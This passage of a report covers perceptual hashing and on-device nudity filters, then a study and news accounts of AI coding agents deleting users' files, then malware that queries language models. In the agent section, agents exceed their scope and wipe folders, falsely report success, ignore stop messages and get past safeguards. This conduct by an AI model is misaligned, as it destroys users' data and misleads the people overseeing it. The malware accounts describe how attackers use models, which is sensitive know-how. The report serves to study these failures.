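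Matching known images works differently. An ordinary hash would be of little use because resizing a picture changes it completely, so engineers use a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Apple announced a system of this kind, called NeuralHash, in August 2021:

1. The iPhone would compute a code for each photo that was about to be uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage.
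2. It would compare the code, in encrypted form, with codes of known child abuse images supplied by child-protection organisations. Neither the phone nor its owner would learn the result.
3. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos. An employee would check them and, if they did show abuse, report the account.

Apple said it tested the hash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. At that rate, a family with 5,000 photos would have about a 1 in 6,700 chance of at least one false match. Apple would not look at any photo until there were about 30 matches.

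A developer found a version of NeuralHash in Apple's software and published a working copy. Within about a day, other people had made pairs of different images with the same code. Brad Dwyer, of the company Roboflow, searched ImageNet, a collection of about 1.4 million ordinary photos, and found two accidental matches among about a trillion possible pairs. Later academic work showed that people could also alter an image slightly so that its code no longer matched. The hash was therefore accurate for ordinary photos but unreliable against people trying to fool it. Apple replied that the final system would have a second, secret hash on its servers. After much criticism from privacy campaigners, the company gave up the plan at the end of 2022, as Bergmann (2026) recounts in *Großbritannien*.

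Apple kept its Communication Safety feature, which uses a classifier on the device to detect nude pictures in children's accounts and blurs them. Bergmann notes that it has been on by default for everyone under 18 since iOS 27. A list of known images couldn't be used to detect these pictures, because one a child has just taken isn't on any list.

Classifiers can make errors that hash matching would not. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his sick toddler's groin for a doctor, and his phone automatically uploaded the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. The police cleared him of any crime, but Google kept his account closed, and he lost more than a decade of emails and photos. A filter on the phone itself would process the same picture with no better information about why he took it.

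Few public figures exist on the accuracy of on-device filters. Bergmann cites Germany's federal police, who found that nearly half of the roughly 206,000 reports forwarded from the United States in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. That share depends on what online services choose to report and what German law forbids, so it doesn't measure a classifier's error rate.

A filter can also cause a dispute without blocking anything. In late 2024 and early 2025, Google installed a component called Android System SafetyCore on many people's phones through a background update, which many owners noticed only afterwards. Some thought it would search their photos and report what it found. Google replied that SafetyCore classifies content on the phone, and only when an app requests it through a feature that users can turn off. One such feature blurs nude pictures in Google Messages.

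GrapheneOS, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, largely agreed with Google. It said SafetyCore did not report anything to Google or anyone else, but regretted that the code and models weren't open for inspection. Owners could uninstall SafetyCore, though some said it later came back. The available evidence supports the complaint about consent but not the fear that the software reported on owners. A notice before installation would probably have prevented much of the suspicion.

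### Britain's demand for filters on phones

The British government first asked companies to build such filters and then decided to compel them. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, published on 8 June 2026, ministers gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's phones and tablets, including devices already in use. Existing filters did not cover the camera, other companies' messaging apps or search. The new filters were to cover the whole device, collect no data and switch off only with proof of age. If the companies did not comply, the government would legislate, with fines and possibly criminal liability for executives.

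Malwarebytes' *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026) described the requirement as an order to build something that doesn't exist. The government's answer was HarmBlock, the filter on HMD's children's phone. Its developer, SafeToNet, calls it "a proven example", but the June announcement does not give an error rate for HarmBlock. HMD also builds the phone around the filter, which is easier than covering every app on every iPhone and Android device.

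On 8 September the minister responsible, Lisa Nandy, reported to Parliament on the talks. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* she credited Apple and Google with "significant commitments", including progress on blocking nude pictures instead of blurring them, but said these did not meet the scale of the crisis. She promised legislation but said the government would reconsider if the companies acted first. Apps that children use would also have to block nudity. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) objected that Apple's tools were already robust and still expanding.

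Other politicians wanted the filters on adults' devices too. In March, Lord Nash, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had already proposed requiring all smartphones and tablets to have software that prevents people from creating, viewing or sharing child sexual abuse material. The proposal, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would "subsequently" extend this to other devices. In November, Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips, a former safeguarding minister, led a cross-party campaign for the same idea. Bergmann reports that phones would check pictures and videos for users of all ages and hide suspected abuse before it appeared on the screen. A compulsory update would add the filter to phones already sold. The campaigners did not specify how accurate the filter would have to be or what should happen after a false alarm.

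Filtering is also harder for a classifier on an adult's phone than on a child's. On a child's phone, the filter only has to recognise nudity, because an age check has established that the user is a child. On an adult's phone, where legal nudity is allowed, it has to estimate the age of the person in the picture. Many 17-year-olds and adults are hard to tell apart by appearance, so the filter would probably block more legal images and miss more illegal ones.

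On 16 November, the communications regulator, Ofcom, said that it had no power under the Online Safety Act to regulate devices, Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. Ofcom's new rules require large platforms to look for abuse images, including previously unknown ones, only in content that users share publicly. A separate part of the Act lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find such material even in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for that software came into force only in September, and Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them.

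The wider plan then gained support within the government. On 1 December, Lynch (2026) reported in *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* that Nandy had said ministers were considering requiring all smartphones to have software that blocks child sexual abuse material. About 50 Labour MPs were reportedly calling for such measures.

### Protection, consent and the next target

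The best argument for a filter on the device is that it can act before an image exists. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, says many of its worst cases begin when an offender pressures a child into making a sexual picture. The offender can then use the picture for blackmail, and abuse often escalates quickly. Nobody can reliably recall a picture after it has left the phone. A platform can remove copies it knows about, but only after the picture has been sent, and it may never see copies in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

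A child under threat may tap "allow" on any warning the phone shows, so the tap may not be real consent, and a filter the child can dismiss is least effective when the child is being threatened. A setting that parents must turn on doesn't help if they don't know about it or never use it. For these reasons, child-protection groups want blocking by default, and many of them supported the June announcement.

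A British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025, according to the UK government. Some of the increase may come from more children learning about the service. Ministers are often less careful with another figure, 91%. Nandy told Parliament that children had produced 91% of "these images" themselves. The official record, Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), marks that passage as corrected the next day. The government's press release gives 91% as the share of abuse reports in 2024 that contained images children had produced themselves. Either way, most of the problem involves new pictures, which matching against a list of known ones would miss.

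The encrypted messaging company Signal rejects compulsory scanning even when it leaves encryption intact. In response to a European proposal in 2024, its president, Meredith Whittaker, argued that examining messages before the app encrypts them undermines encryption as much as breaking it would. This is a strong argument against a system that reports what it finds, such as Apple's 2021 plan. It applies less directly to the British plan, under which the phone would stop the user from sending a picture but keep it confidential.

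In *Former minister calls for device-level spyware on Britons' phones* (2026), Big Brother Watch called the proposed blurring filter "experimental AI spyware". "Experimental" seems fair, since the filter has no published error rates. "Spyware" usually means software that sends information to someone else, and a filter that keeps its results on the phone does not do that.

Abelson and Anderson raise a more lasting objection, that the list of targets will grow. An update can change both what the software looks for and what it does with a match. Users can't easily check either, because a classifier's settings are millions of numbers and a list of abuse images has to stay secret. Green Dam's files contained readable words, but a neural network has no equivalent of FalunWord for an outsider to find. Researchers could test whether a model reacts to political pictures, but they can only test for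 subjects they think of.

Both Green Dam and the British debate offer some evidence of this widening. Green Dam was labelled as child protection but included political lists from the start. In Britain, the June announcement included a promise that the change would not affect devices used by adults who verify their age, but by December ministers were considering a filter on every smartphone. The British case does not prove that filters always spread, because Nash had proposed the broader version before the government made its narrower demand, the target is still sexual images of children, and each step has been public. A government that wanted to add political content would need a new model, cooperation from Apple and Google, and either a change in the law or a willingness to ignore it. But it would no longer need to persuade anyone to put a filter on the phone, the step that met the most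 resistance in 2021.

Consent is easiest to establish for a product like HMD's, which a parent knowingly buys for a young child. It is weaker for a 17-year-old who has no say, and weaker still for an adult who must prove their age to use a phone they own. A child-protection filter can be justified without the user's consent, as seat-belt laws are, but then its supporters need to show that it works and give people a way to challenge its mistakes. Neither the June announcement nor the principles published in September describe how people could challenge mistakes.

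### Why a security tool would accept the filter

Little about a lawful filter would trigger a virus scanner. The filter arrives in an official update with the manufacturer's digital signature, which scanners usually trust. Its code won't match any known malware unless a security company adds it to the list. Reading pictures and drawing over the screen are also normal for system software. Green Dam behaved more suspiciously because it inserted code into other programs and inspected their internet traffic, but some anti-virus programs did the same for good reasons.

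Security apps on a phone also can't examine much of the operating system, because they are subject to the same sandbox that keeps apps out of each other's files. Even a tool that detected the filter could not determine whether it was unwanted.

Security companies have been reluctant to act against well-known firms. In 2005 the researcher Mark Russinovich discovered that Sony BMG music CDs installed copy-protection software on customers' PCs and hid it with a technique also used in malware. Anti-virus products had failed to warn people about it for months. The first updates from several companies removed the part that hid the software but left the copy protection in place. Security companies would have even more reason for caution about flagging a filter that the law requires, since removing it might break the law or disable the phone.

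Security tools can warn users about a program without calling it a virus, as Kaspersky's software does with stalkerware. Stalkerware apps are commercial products that people install on a partner's phone to follow the partner's messages and movements. Their makers often market them as parental controls, and many security products long treated them as legal software of little concern. In 2019, after pressure from Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Kaspersky began showing a specific privacy alert when its software found one. The alert describes what the app can do and lets the phone's user decide how to respond. A similar notice for built-in filters could state what the filter examines, whether it can delete or report anything, and who can change its targets. Apple and Google would first have to make that information available, because a security app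 can't get it on its own.

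## Reports of AI agents that deleted their users' files

An AI agent decides what to delete as it works, so it has no word list for researchers to read. Most evidence about agents' deletions therefore comes from users who complained afterwards. The first systematic study of these complaints is based on 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### Collecting and labelling the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. They came from GitHub (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities (11). They involve 13 harnesses, most often Anthropic's Claude Code (97) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

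They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 were weaknesses, meaning flaws without demonstrated harm. The damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lack the relevant detail.

The researchers first read 100 reports and defined their labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed its work on the rest and kept refining the definitions. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of failure exist, but the exact counts depend on the final definitions.

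Agents slightly more often damaged files by writing to them than deleted them. They replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files or filled them with invented data. A damaged file still appears in its folder, so its owner may miss the damage more easily than a deletion. In 42% of reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets such as passwords (13%). Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, destroyed 110 legal documents stored in iCloud. It copied the empty placeholder files that represented them on the computer, then deleted the originals.

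In 68% of the reports that record the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 21%, the agent recognised the damage and apologised, and in the rest it gave the false accounts mentioned earlier. Users therefore can't rely on an agent's own summary of its work to reveal deletions.

Users did better, with 83% noticing the harm immediately, 10% noticing later and 8% never noticing. Most of that 8% had passwords leaked in cases that security researchers reported, so the figure is of little use for estimating how often users overlook deleted files. Users who never notice a deleted file also don't report it, so those cases are missing from the data.

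Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss, with 23% total and 17% partial. Another 31% were easy to reverse, often with one command in Git, a program that keeps a history of changes to code. The remaining 29% took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring a backup. Few families keep their photos in Git, so they probably recover lost files less often.

### Failures in the model, the harness and the user's review

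Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. These counts overlap because many reports have several causes, and the counts in the table overlap too.

| Where | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Model | Wrong goal | 76 | Deletes years of teaching materials instead of archiving them |
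| Model | Wrong scope | 50 | Deletes all the project's code when the user said to delete only files the agent had created |
| Model | Incorrect use of a tool | 27 | Misplaced quotation marks lead to a wiped drive |
| Model | Instruction not followed | 56 | Discards three days of stored work despite a written rule |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | A web page's hidden text causes a password leak |
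| Harness | Rules that don't cover the command line | 77 | Blocks a deletion by one route but not by another |
| Harness | Filter that checks a command's wording | 52 | Treats a harmful command as safe |
| Harness | Sandbox that doesn't suit the work | 41 | Blocks a program's tests, then offers to rerun them outside |
| Harness | Fixed policy | 130 | Lets the agent write anywhere in the project |
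| User | Automatic approval | 80 | Turns off all requests for permission |
| User | Uninformative request | 31 | Approves a setup script without seeing what it contains |

The harness appears to be the main cause partly because its total includes many reports in which no file was lost. Some users complained that the harness asked for permission too often, and a few requested clearer warnings. These design problems help explain why people switch protections off, but they shouldn't count as much as a wiped drive. The researchers' better argument for concentrating on the harness is that models will keep making mistakes and something else has to catch them.

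In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection because it was preventing the agent from removing duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A more selective protection might have let the agent remove the duplicates while still blocking the later deletion.

### Deletions aimed at the wrong place

The best-known cases began with a reasonable request to clean something up. The agent tried to delete disposable files, but its command deleted other files.

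Google's programming tool Antigravity has a Turbo mode that runs commands without asking for confirmation. In late 2025 a user asked it to clear a project's cache, a store of temporary files that the software can rebuild. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the agent instead deleted everything on the D: drive, including the user's media. Zhong and colleagues list the cause as a fault in handling quotation marks. On a Windows command line, quotation marks keep a folder's address together when it contains spaces. If they are mishandled, the command may receive only part of the address and act on a whole drive instead of one folder.

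The agent apologised and suggested recovery software, but the software couldn't restore the media. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's forum, another user reported that a misread folder address had led to the deletion of essential Windows files and the user's profile from the C: drive. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a similar mistake outside Google, in which one misplaced backslash caused a script meant to remove temporary folders to erase a drive.

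In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer reported that it had deleted almost every file on a Mac. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the developer Bruno Lemos then reported losing a company's working database to the same model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering, replied that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the model tried to reuse a variable called $HOME (reproduced in Willison, 16 July 2026).

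A variable is a named value that programs can look up. On a Mac or a Linux computer, $HOME holds the address of the user's home folder, which contains Documents, Pictures and most of the person's other files. The accident probably went roughly like this:

1. The agent needs a temporary folder for a job, and tries to make $HOME point to it.
2. When the job is done, the agent deletes whatever $HOME points to.
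3. If the change in step 1 failed or no longer applies, $HOME still points to the real home folder, and the agent deletes that.

Sottiaux called the last step "an honest mistake". It happened when users had given Codex full access to the machine, with no sandbox and without auto review. The trade publication Techzine describes auto review as a feature designed to detect and block such risky actions. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, notes that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions took place behind the sandbox or in the modes that require approval. Sandboxes may therefore help prevent deletions, but there are few reported cases, and nobody has published how many people were using each mode.

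A mistaken address doesn't explain what happened to Lemos's database. According to Vaughan, the model decided unprompted to run what it called "destructive integration tests". OpenAI had described this sort of conduct in the system card, the document it publishes about a model's tested behaviour. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* summarises OpenAI's warning that the model could look for another way to complete a task and take destructive action instead of asking the user. Instructions to be especially persistent made this worse.

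OpenAI promised a full post-mortem within days, and accounts of its remedies appeared in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists three: an instruction to Codex not to reuse system variables for temporary clean-up, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and further training against destructive behaviour. Codex now also checks what a command will delete before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The checks are probably the most dependable of these remedies, because a model can disregard an instruction and training only makes destructive behaviour less likely. A check that looks up the actual folder would have caught the $HOME mistake whatever the model had been trying to do. It would help less if an agent deliberately deleted the wrong thing.

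Anthropic's models have also wiped home folders. In December 2025, Claude Code added a tilde, the symbol for the home folder, to the end of a list of folders to delete (quoted in Willison, 2025). Docker, a company that sells tools for isolating programs, describes a case from November 2025 in which the agent accidentally created a folder named with a tilde. When it tried to delete that folder, the tilde in its command referred to the user's home folder instead. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 5 had deleted a home folder it had mistaken for a temporary backup (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*). Another developer lost a 700-gigabyte home folder while testing safeguards against deletion (Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*).

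The accident of September 2026 involved Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. A clean-up program should remove the junction and leave the files it points to alone. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing old stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the test environment contained junctions to the live project. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, attributes the fault to a clean-up script that the agent had written itself.

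TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* gives the exact count as 48,218. The script also damaged the local Git repository beyond recovery, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. A request for approval might not have prevented the deletion, because the script's apparent purpose was to clear a test folder and a person would have had to know about the junctions to see the danger.

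Programmers made all of these mistakes by hand long before they had agents. The mistakes are also not typical of the 290 reports, in which agents used a tool incorrectly much less often than they pursued the wrong goal or went beyond the task. Docker recounts a more typical case. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files. Checking that a command targets the intended folder doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong folder.

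### Stop messages that failed

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps. The agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails despite a safety rule against doing so. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records that Yue tried repeatedly to stop it remotely and finally had to intervene physically.

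A stop message sent through a chat reaches the model as text, so it works only if the harness delivers it in time and the model acts on it. Ending the agent's program on the computer doesn't depend on the model's response, so a remote stop control should end the program directly. Protecting the computer's files wouldn't have saved the emails, because an agent with access to an online mailbox can delete messages that aren't stored on the computer.

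Even a working stop control helps only if someone notices the problem. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who told Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder. The user noticed it was deleting files across the C: drive only when error messages appeared, and lost about 700 gigabytes. In the September case, the developer would have had less than two minutes to react.

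Sometimes the agent detects the deletion before the user does. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, describes a case in which Claude Code detected that files were disappearing and tried to stop its own deletion script, but the script had already run for four minutes. By then the solid-state drive had received TRIM commands and erased the data, so recovery programs could list the files' names but found only zeros in place of their contents.

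### Approval fatigue

When users are asked to approve each command, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The prompts therefore prevent fewer of these losses than they should.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, though most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. When Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, the developer site Hyrax reports. People missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they blocked about 17%, and fatigue lowered that to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

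Part of the problem is that approval requests are hard to judge, because they usually show the command but not which files it will change. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the script could contain anything. In their tests of simple file operations, one of the commands Codex wrote was 330 characters long. In another report, a user had repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the requests.

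People seem to check plans more carefully than individual commands. According to Hyrax, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. They may often do so because they want something else rather than because they have spotted a danger, but a plan is at least written in ordinary language. Asking users to approve one clear list of files to delete might be a better safeguard than asking them to approve fifty commands.

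Anthropic responded by letting an AI classifier decide which commands to block. It made this "auto mode" the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August 2026. In the same test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than people did, but let through the other 116. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that customers finish more work in auto mode.

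Sandboxes can also frustrate users into turning them off. Another user in the Codex thread started with the sandbox on, but gave the agent full access because the sandbox kept blocking legitimate work. The agent then deleted about 240 gigabytes, including much of the Downloads folder, and the user discovered the loss after a restart.

### How these accidents differ from malware

An empty Pictures folder doesn't show whether a wiper or an AI agent deleted the files. An attacker has to get a wiper onto the machine and obtain permission to destroy files, and a defender has a chance to catch it at either step. A defender doesn't get those chances with an agent, because the user has already installed it and given it that permission.

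These incidents are in some ways easier to handle than wiper attacks because the software has no hostile author. The agents aren't built to survive removal, and when they delete a file, they don't usually overwrite it to prevent recovery. The maker also wants to fix the fault and can update the product for everyone, as OpenAI did.

An agent without malicious intent may still try to get around a blocked command if the block keeps it from finishing its task. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code got past three layers of security to complete its work. Defenders therefore need barriers that hold against such persistence even when nobody is attacking. Prompt injection removes the distinction between a persistent agent and an attack, because the agent is then following an attacker's orders.

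### No count of harmless sessions

These reports can't establish how likely an agent is to delete something, because nobody has published the number of sessions that ended without harm. If, for illustration, the 158 confirmed incidents came from ten million sessions, the rate would be about one in 63,000. If only one victim in a hundred had posted a public report, it would be about one in 630. The reports are consistent with either rate, but an owner might accept the first risk and refuse the second.

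People also choose what to post, and they are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than about one missing document. Claude Code has 97 reports and Cursor has 37, but Claude Code isn't necessarily more dangerous, because the counts depend on how many people use each product and where its maker takes complaints. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 deletions were extremely rare, but it was describing the handful of reports it had investigated, and some people who lost files may never have contacted the company.

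Details of individual cases are often unreliable. TechRadar calls the victim of the Antigravity deletion a developer, while OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* describes a photographer from Greece who was not a developer. The account of the 48,218 files comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

Some explanations come only from the agent. Claude itself diagnosed the stray tilde, but it pointed to a specific command in a log, so a person could check the diagnosis. By contrast, Saw_Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, quotes an agent's confession that a deletion command "went rogue" after more than 16 minutes. The confession doesn't explain why this happened, and Google passed the case to its engineers. A model writes such explanations after the event, and they can be plausible but wrong. The harness's log of commands is much better evidence, if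 the agent hasn't deleted it.

Reports have continued with newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for wrecking a server at a cost of more than $10,000. It is hard to tell from such reports whether newer models make fewer of these mistakes, because people also give them longer tasks and watch them less.

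## AI-driven malware and intrusions found in the field

The agents that wiped home folders were trying to help their users, but attackers use the same kind of model for theft and extortion. Since 2025, security analysts have been finding malware that queries a model while it runs. Most of this malware copies data and leaves the original files in place. The clearest case of destruction involved a company's databases rather than personal devices.

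### Malware that queries a model

In June 2025 Google's analysts found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using malware against Ukraine that got some of its instructions from a language model. Malware normally carries its instructions in its own code. Google calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), it was the first malware the company had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

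PROMPTSTEAL was malware disguised as an image generator. While the user was making pictures, it sent pre-written requests to an open model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The model wrote commands to list details of the computer and to copy documents from the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders. The program ran these commands without checking them, and ordinary code sent the results to the attackers' server. The original files were left intact, so an integrity check would not have detected the theft.

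A programmer could easily have written the same commands in advance. The attackers probably gained most from keeping the commands out of the program's file, where a signature scanner would look for them. But this made the attackers depend on an outside service. The program probably used stolen access tokens to reach the model, and if someone had cancelled those tokens, it could not have collected anything.

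PROMPTFLUX is more like a classic virus, because it tries to copy itself to USB sticks and shared network drives. It was designed to have Gemini, Google's model, rewrite its code so that scanners would no longer recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. But its author had disabled the self-updating function in code that Google examined, and Google judged that the malware could not yet break into anyone's device. Google classed it as experimental, along with PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, and disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX.

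Google saw criminals using QUIETVAULT, which steals the access tokens that programmers use for GitHub and for npm, a library of shared code. Ordinary code takes the tokens. The malware then prompts any AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer to search for more secrets, and uploads what they find to a public GitHub page. The attacker doesn't have to supply or pay for a model, and the search runs through a program the owner installed and trusts. QUIETVAULT destroys nothing, but the owner has to change any password it publishes.

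### Google's findings in 2026

Google's May update, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), examined malware for Android phones. The security company ESET had discovered this program, PROMPTSPY, which gives an attacker remote control of a phone. Its AI component works in a loop:

1. The program converts what is on the screen into a text description, including the position of each button.
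2. It sends the description to Gemini, together with a goal.
3. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe at a particular point.
4. The program performs the action on the phone.

ESET found PROMPTSPY using Gemini to pin itself in the list of recent apps, which helped it keep running. A fixed list of taps would often fail because screens differ between phones. Google's analysts later noticed that the goal was separate from the rest of the prompt, and concluded that the designers probably meant the program to handle other tasks too. They did not report anyone using it to delete files.

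When someone tries to uninstall PROMPTSPY, it places an invisible layer over the Uninstall button. The layer absorbs the taps, so the button seems not to work. This trick doesn't appear to need an AI model. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store, and said that Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, protects phones against known versions.

By September the analysts were describing attacks in which agents carried out much more of each attack. In one, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and used a coding chatbot and written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned other systems for weaknesses and collected thousands of passwords and access keys in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). They also fixed their own errors. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's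 incident-response business, reconstructed the attack. The published accounts mention theft but no destruction of data.

CyberInsider reported that Google's analysts considered the speed and independence of this attack new, but not its techniques. The analysts also said they had not seen criminals or spies use a fully autonomous system against real targets. SiliconANGLE applies this statement to attack systems in general, while CyberInsider limits it to systems that find and exploit previously unknown flaws without help. The narrower version is easier to reconcile with the ransomware attack that another company had reported in July.

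### Ransomware that lost the key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considered the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. In late June, the agent entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords, and then attacked a second server that held a company's databases.

There it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, the settings that a company's services need to run, and deleted the originals and their history. It then issued commands to delete whole databases. Its code included a comment that the data was already backed up elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. The agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the attacker could not have restored the settings even if the victim had paid. In *Ransomware*, the security company WatchGuard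 therefore lists the attack as both ransomware and a wiper.

Losing the key may have been a mistake, since an extortionist usually wants victims to believe that paying works. The ransom note also suggests carelessness. Its Bitcoin address is a standard example from programmers' documentation, which a model could have memorised in training. The address is a working account, though, and Clark could not establish whether the attacker controlled it. If the model reproduced the example, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

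The agent issued more than 600 separate commands or scripts, and several kinds of evidence suggest that a model was in control. The commands contained long explanations of their own purpose, which people rarely write in code they will use once. After a failed login, the agent found the likely cause and issued a correct repair within 31 seconds. It also responded sensibly to ordinary sentences that someone had planted on the server. A script could work that fast and a person could understand the sentences, but it is hard to explain both together without a model.

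Clark told CyberScoop that a person had still chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). The agent also had a database administrator's password that it had not found during the break-in, so someone had probably obtained it earlier. "End to end" therefore describes the break-in and the damage, but not the preparation. Expel, another security company, made light of the alarm in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

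Sysdig probably caught the attack because it had set up a decoy server. Clark doesn't call the first server a decoy, but the references to planted text and to files captured inside a "jail" suggest that it was. If so, the case reveals little about how soon an ordinary company would have noticed. In addition, most of the evidence comes from commands captured on that first server, not from an examination of the damaged databases.

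The same attacker returned to the same server in July, as described in Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*. This time the agent had a purpose-built encryption program, ENCFORGE. The two attacks divided the work differently:

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's main job | Finding the databases and writing the commands that damaged them | Getting ENCFORGE onto the machine and starting it |
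| What did the encrypting | A function built into the database | ENCFORGE, an ordinary compiled program |
| What it could encrypt | Settings in one database | About 180 types of file across a whole machine |
| What happened to the key | Nobody kept it | ENCFORGE locks it so that only the attacker can recover it |
| Could paying have worked? | No | Yes, if the attacker kept their word |

After its first attempt to deliver ENCFORGE failed, the agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts and had a working method in less than five and a half minutes. In its account, Sysdig does not say how many files ENCFORGE encrypted.

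No antivirus product recognised ENCFORGE when Clark checked, because it was new. AI had little to do with this, since ENCFORGE contains no model and its code does not change as it runs. Its behaviour is much easier to recognise, because it gives every file it encrypts a new ending. Clark recommends an alarm that goes off when many files with that ending suddenly appear.

ENCFORGE mainly targets trained AI models, which can cost a company $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. The version Sysdig found was made for Linux servers, but its makers evidently had other kinds of computers in mind too. Its list of targeted files includes Apple Pages and Numbers documents, and it contains functions for disabling recovery on Windows.

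### A thief that asks Claude what to take first

VOLTA is an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other valuable data, and it targets personal Windows computers. Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of it on 31 October (Fetterman, 2026, in *Appraisal by AI*), after first seeing a sample on 11 October.

VOLTA uses ordinary code to steal saved passwords, payment cards, keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and the stored logins that keep people signed in to services such as Discord and Roblox. It also uses these logins straight away, for example to search the victim's Gmail for order confirmations and find out where they live, according to *Infostealer VOLTA lässt Claude Beute bewerten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

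After stealing the data, VOLTA sends a summary of it to a language model, by default Anthropic's Claude, and asks for a list of the victim's assets ranked by how much money a criminal could make from them. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* explains that if one model refuses, the program can try another or skip the step. A refusal by Claude therefore protects the victim very little, because VOLTA already has the data.

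The ranking saves the criminals work. *The VOLTA infostealer*, an episode of the same research group's podcast Talos Takes, describes stealing data as easy and working out which victims are worth the effort as slow. A criminal with ten thousand stolen profiles might once have looked closely at only a few, but a model can sort them, so someone with modest savings is less likely to be overlooked. Anthropic reported that an extortionist had already used Claude for a similar purpose in 2025, having it analyse stolen financial records to decide how much ransom to demand.

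None of VOLTA's published functions deletes the owner's files. VOLTA sends its results to the criminal through the messaging service Telegram and deletes itself when it has finished. A scan the next day might therefore find no malware even if someone else already controls the owner's accounts.

### An invited agent with orders to delete

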